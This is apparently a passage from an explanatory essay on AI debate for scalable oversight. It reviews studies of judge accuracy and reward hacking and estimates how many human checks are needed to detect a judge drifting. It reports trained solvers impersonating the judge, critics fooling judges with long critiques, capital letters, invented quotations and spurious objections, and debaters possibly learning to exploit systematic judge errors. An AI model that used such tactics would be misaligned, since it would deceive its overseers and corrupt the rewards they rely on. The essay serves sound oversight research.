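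Arnesen, Rein and Michael carried out more of the plan in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human judgments that Michael et al. and Khan et al. had collected. Those two projects produced at most about 6,400 transcript-based judgments, so the training set could be no larger than that. Reusing them meant nobody had to judge new debates to train the judge.

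Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants are right half the time. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated. This suggests that a few thousand human judgments can improve a capable model, even though 569 samples of human reasoning did not improve a weaker one.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model that first learned to imitate existing debates about QuALITY stories. In self-play, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. If the rewards were *r*₁ and *r*₂, training pushed the model to prefer the first speech with probability

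1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*r*₁ − *r*₂))),

where γ is a constant. With γ at 10, rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 88%, while rewards of 0.8 and 0.79 give 52%. The usual version of this method, direct preference optimization, records only which speech was better, so it treats a narrow win and a clear one alike. A judge that gives well-calibrated probabilities therefore provides more information per verdict.

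The judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher after this training, although the debaters' rewards had not depended on knowing the right answers. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar improvement. According to Arnesen and colleagues, earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved accuracy either.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was much smaller when the judge read two consultants' cases side by side, one for each answer. So debate's benefit here may have come more from the judge reading both sides than from the debaters' replies to each other. Still, the judge did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

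The four-point improvement is in the machine judge's accuracy, and people might have responded differently to the trained debaters. The experiment also covers the plan only up to self-play, so it does not show how many new human verdicts the judge would need to keep up with debaters that continue to improve.

### Debate compared with ordinary AI feedback

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used no human judgments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout training.

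In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, another copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each attempt. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. People could not realistically vote this often, because 100,000 debates would take 800,000 verdicts, or 120,000 hours at nine minutes each.

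Kenton and colleagues used their answer key only to measure the results in these two conditions. In a third condition, they used it to provide the reward, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge sees the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
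| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key, a small gain of two percentage points. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with debate as training continued, while in the baseline it fell even as the judge's rewards kept rising. Without an answer key, a team would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop, so a stable method is much safer to use.

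To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right ones it rejects, the coefficient is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

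Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. A judge that accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the 30 wrong ones makes 84 correct verdicts, and its coefficient is 0.61. After the solver learns to be more persuasive, the judge accepts 69 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. It still makes 72 correct verdicts, but its coefficient falls to 0.20 because it now accepts nearly everything. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96, even though the solver is no better at maths.

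In the baseline, the solver learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with debate did not develop these habits, although they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

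The comparison has some weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also reduced the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower learning might delay hacking, so these settings may explain part of debate's stability, though they do not readily explain its higher peak.

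Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Debate still helped, and adding a third turn, a rebuttal in which the solver answered the critic, helped more. Training with the weaker judge and a rebuttal produced a solver almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal did not help with the standard judge, so longer debates may be useful mainly when the judge cannot work out the answer alone.

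### Critics that learn to fool the judge

Debate controlled the solver's attempts to fool the judge, but the critic also tried to fool it. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. But a short limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

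Even with the limit, critics rarely conceded late in training, though they were instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some pointed out real gaps, while others complained about ambiguous wording. When the judge was weak, critics invented quotations and made false claims in bold or capital letters.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that some dishonesty by the critic is acceptable. They keep only the solver after training, so they care whether the critic's attacks make it more accurate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that the critic's capital letters and demands for a verdict are hacking, which they want to reduce.

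This defence depends on the critic doing less damage to the rewards of right solutions than to those of wrong ones. The judge can become much less accurate and still favour right solutions by the same margin. For example, if 70% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts 90% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones gives the correct verdict 72% of the time. If the critic then learns to attack everything, and the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 48%. A right solution is still 20 percentage points more likely to earn the reward, so the solver still has a reason to be right.

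This may help explain a result from Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker machine judge, and the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for the models, which led Wells and colleagues to limit the length of the solver's reasoning. Both experiments show that debate can improve the solver and that critics tend to hack the judge, but their results differ on whether debate reduces hacking or makes it worse overall.

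Protocols with stronger theoretical guarantees can also fail in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol intended to prevent obfuscated arguments. They designed the rewards to match the theory, but its assumptions did not hold in practice. The theory requires models to find at least approximately the best reply, and real models do not always do so.

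The problem persists without an opponent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that when models train on their own judgments without a reference answer, their verdicts do not reliably track correctness. Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions side by side, as people do when they produce ordinary preference data. The solver hacked this judge even faster than the baseline judge.

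### When a critique improves the reward

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the rewards without training any debaters. A stronger model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The answers could be checked automatically, so the experiment needed no human judgments.

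Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by between 7 and 16 points on a scale that weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally. In these three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judges also checked much less of the work once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it.

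Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, they accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than in consultancy, while rejecting about as many right ones. This is useful in training because rewarding the model for a mistake is worse than failing to reward it for a right solution.

Further rounds after the first critique did not make the machine judges more accurate. If the same were true of people, human judges could read one solution and one objection instead of a whole debate. But the machine judges could see the entire problem, while the human judges of story debates depended on the debaters for their evidence. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether later rounds help during training, when a critic that always has the last word might learn to exploit it.

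They suggest checking before training whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. This requires some solutions whose correctness is known, which a program can supply for coding problems. For questions without such a test, people would have to label a sample. That might be a better use of a few hundred human judgments than adding them to a training set of many thousands. However, the evidence that these two conditions predict success is limited because it comes from only five pairings.

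### Whether machine verdicts can replace human ones

A machine judge that replaces people could either predict what they would decide, as in the plan by Michael and colleagues, or try to find the right answer itself. The GPT-4o judge in the study by Rahman and colleagues was right more often than the human judges but agreed with them in only about two-thirds of debates. Such a judge might still give useful rewards, but researchers could not assume that a debater trained on its verdicts would also convince people, or that people would notice the lies it notices.

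Machine judges often benefit less from debate than people do. In a 2024 study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested machine judges without training any debaters. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on tasks that hid nothing from the judge, such as maths and coding, than in experiments that hid a story from the judge. In later experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped human judges but made some model judges more accurate and others less accurate.

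A debate between capable models may be too difficult for a weak judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models discuss expert-level questions on which they disagreed and at least one was right. After an ordinary debate, weak machine judges were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between the two answers. When the models could instead change their minds and look for the source of their disagreement, the judges were right 62.1% of the time. This works only if the models cooperate honestly, and a model rewarded for persuading the judge might learn to pretend to agree or to misstate the disagreement.

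It also matters whether a judge's mistakes are random or systematic. If a judge errs at random in 12% of debates, the honest debater wins 88% of the time on every question, so over many debates the reward favours honesty. If the judge is wrong every time on the same 12% of questions, lying always wins on those questions, and more debates would teach the debater to lie there more consistently. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

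Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries of different judges as a possible remedy, since one judge may resist an argument that fools another. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges. Voting made people more accurate, but no way of combining language models significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. When similar models discussed a question, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. Adding copies of the same machine judge is therefore a poor defence against systematic errors.

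Machine judges are still the practical choice for most of a training run. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can produce millions of tokens, far too many for a person to read in time to supply a reward. They expect current AI systems to judge the next generation, while people design the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol.

### How many human checks would reveal drift

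Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not say how large an audit should be. Kenton and colleagues measured how far their judge drifted from an answer key during training, but we cannot tell from this how many human verdicts would have been needed to detect the drift. We can estimate that number from the accuracy of human judges.

If a machine judge and a human judge are each right in 88% of debates and make unrelated mistakes, they are both right or both wrong, and so agree, in 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of debates. If training lowers the machine judge's accuracy to 78%, agreement falls to 71%. Because the human judge also makes mistakes, the ten-point drop in accuracy lowers agreement by less than eight points.

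The table shows how many debates people would have to judge for an 80% chance of detecting such a drop at the 5% significance level. The calculation assumes that researchers already know the original rate of agreement, which they could measure by running the machine judge on debates that people have already judged. Each pooled verdict comes from six people and is assumed to be right 96.5% of the time.

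| Fall in the machine judge's accuracy | Human verdicts | Debates | Judgments | Hours at 9 minutes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 88% to 78% | One per debate | 240 | 240 | 36 |
| 88% to 78% | Six pooled per debate | 130 | 770 | 115 |
| 88% to 83% | One per debate | 940 | 940 | 140 |

Pooling is an inefficient way to detect drift, since it takes about three times as many judgments.

One check is not enough because debaters keep changing during training. With ten checks, correcting for the extra chances of a false alarm raises the number of judgments per check to about 400. All ten checks would take 4,000 judgments, or 600 hours of work, which comes to $21,000 in wages at $35 an hour. That is about 4% of the time people would need to judge 100,000 debates. It would also use up nearly all the QuALITY stories available to a group of 21 judges.

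These checks cannot detect a trick that fools people and the machine judge equally well, because the two would continue to agree. A team can look for such tricks by including questions with known answers. About 100 debates on these questions would be enough to detect a fall in the machine judge's accuracy from 88% to 78%, without any human judging. But the debaters might use different tricks on questions that have no known answer, so people would still need to examine some of those debates.

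Reading transcripts can reveal obvious hacking much sooner. When 90% of solutions impersonated the judge, someone who read three solutions had a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one that did. Rarer tricks take far more reading to find, and the reader must also recognise them as tricks.

Once people have found a new trick, they still have to stop it from fooling the judge. They could add new verdicts to the judge's training data, change the rules, or restrict the debaters, as Kenton and colleagues did with the word limit. Changing a rule may require only a few examples of the trick. Retraining the judge could require many more, and the debaters would then start adapting to the new judge.
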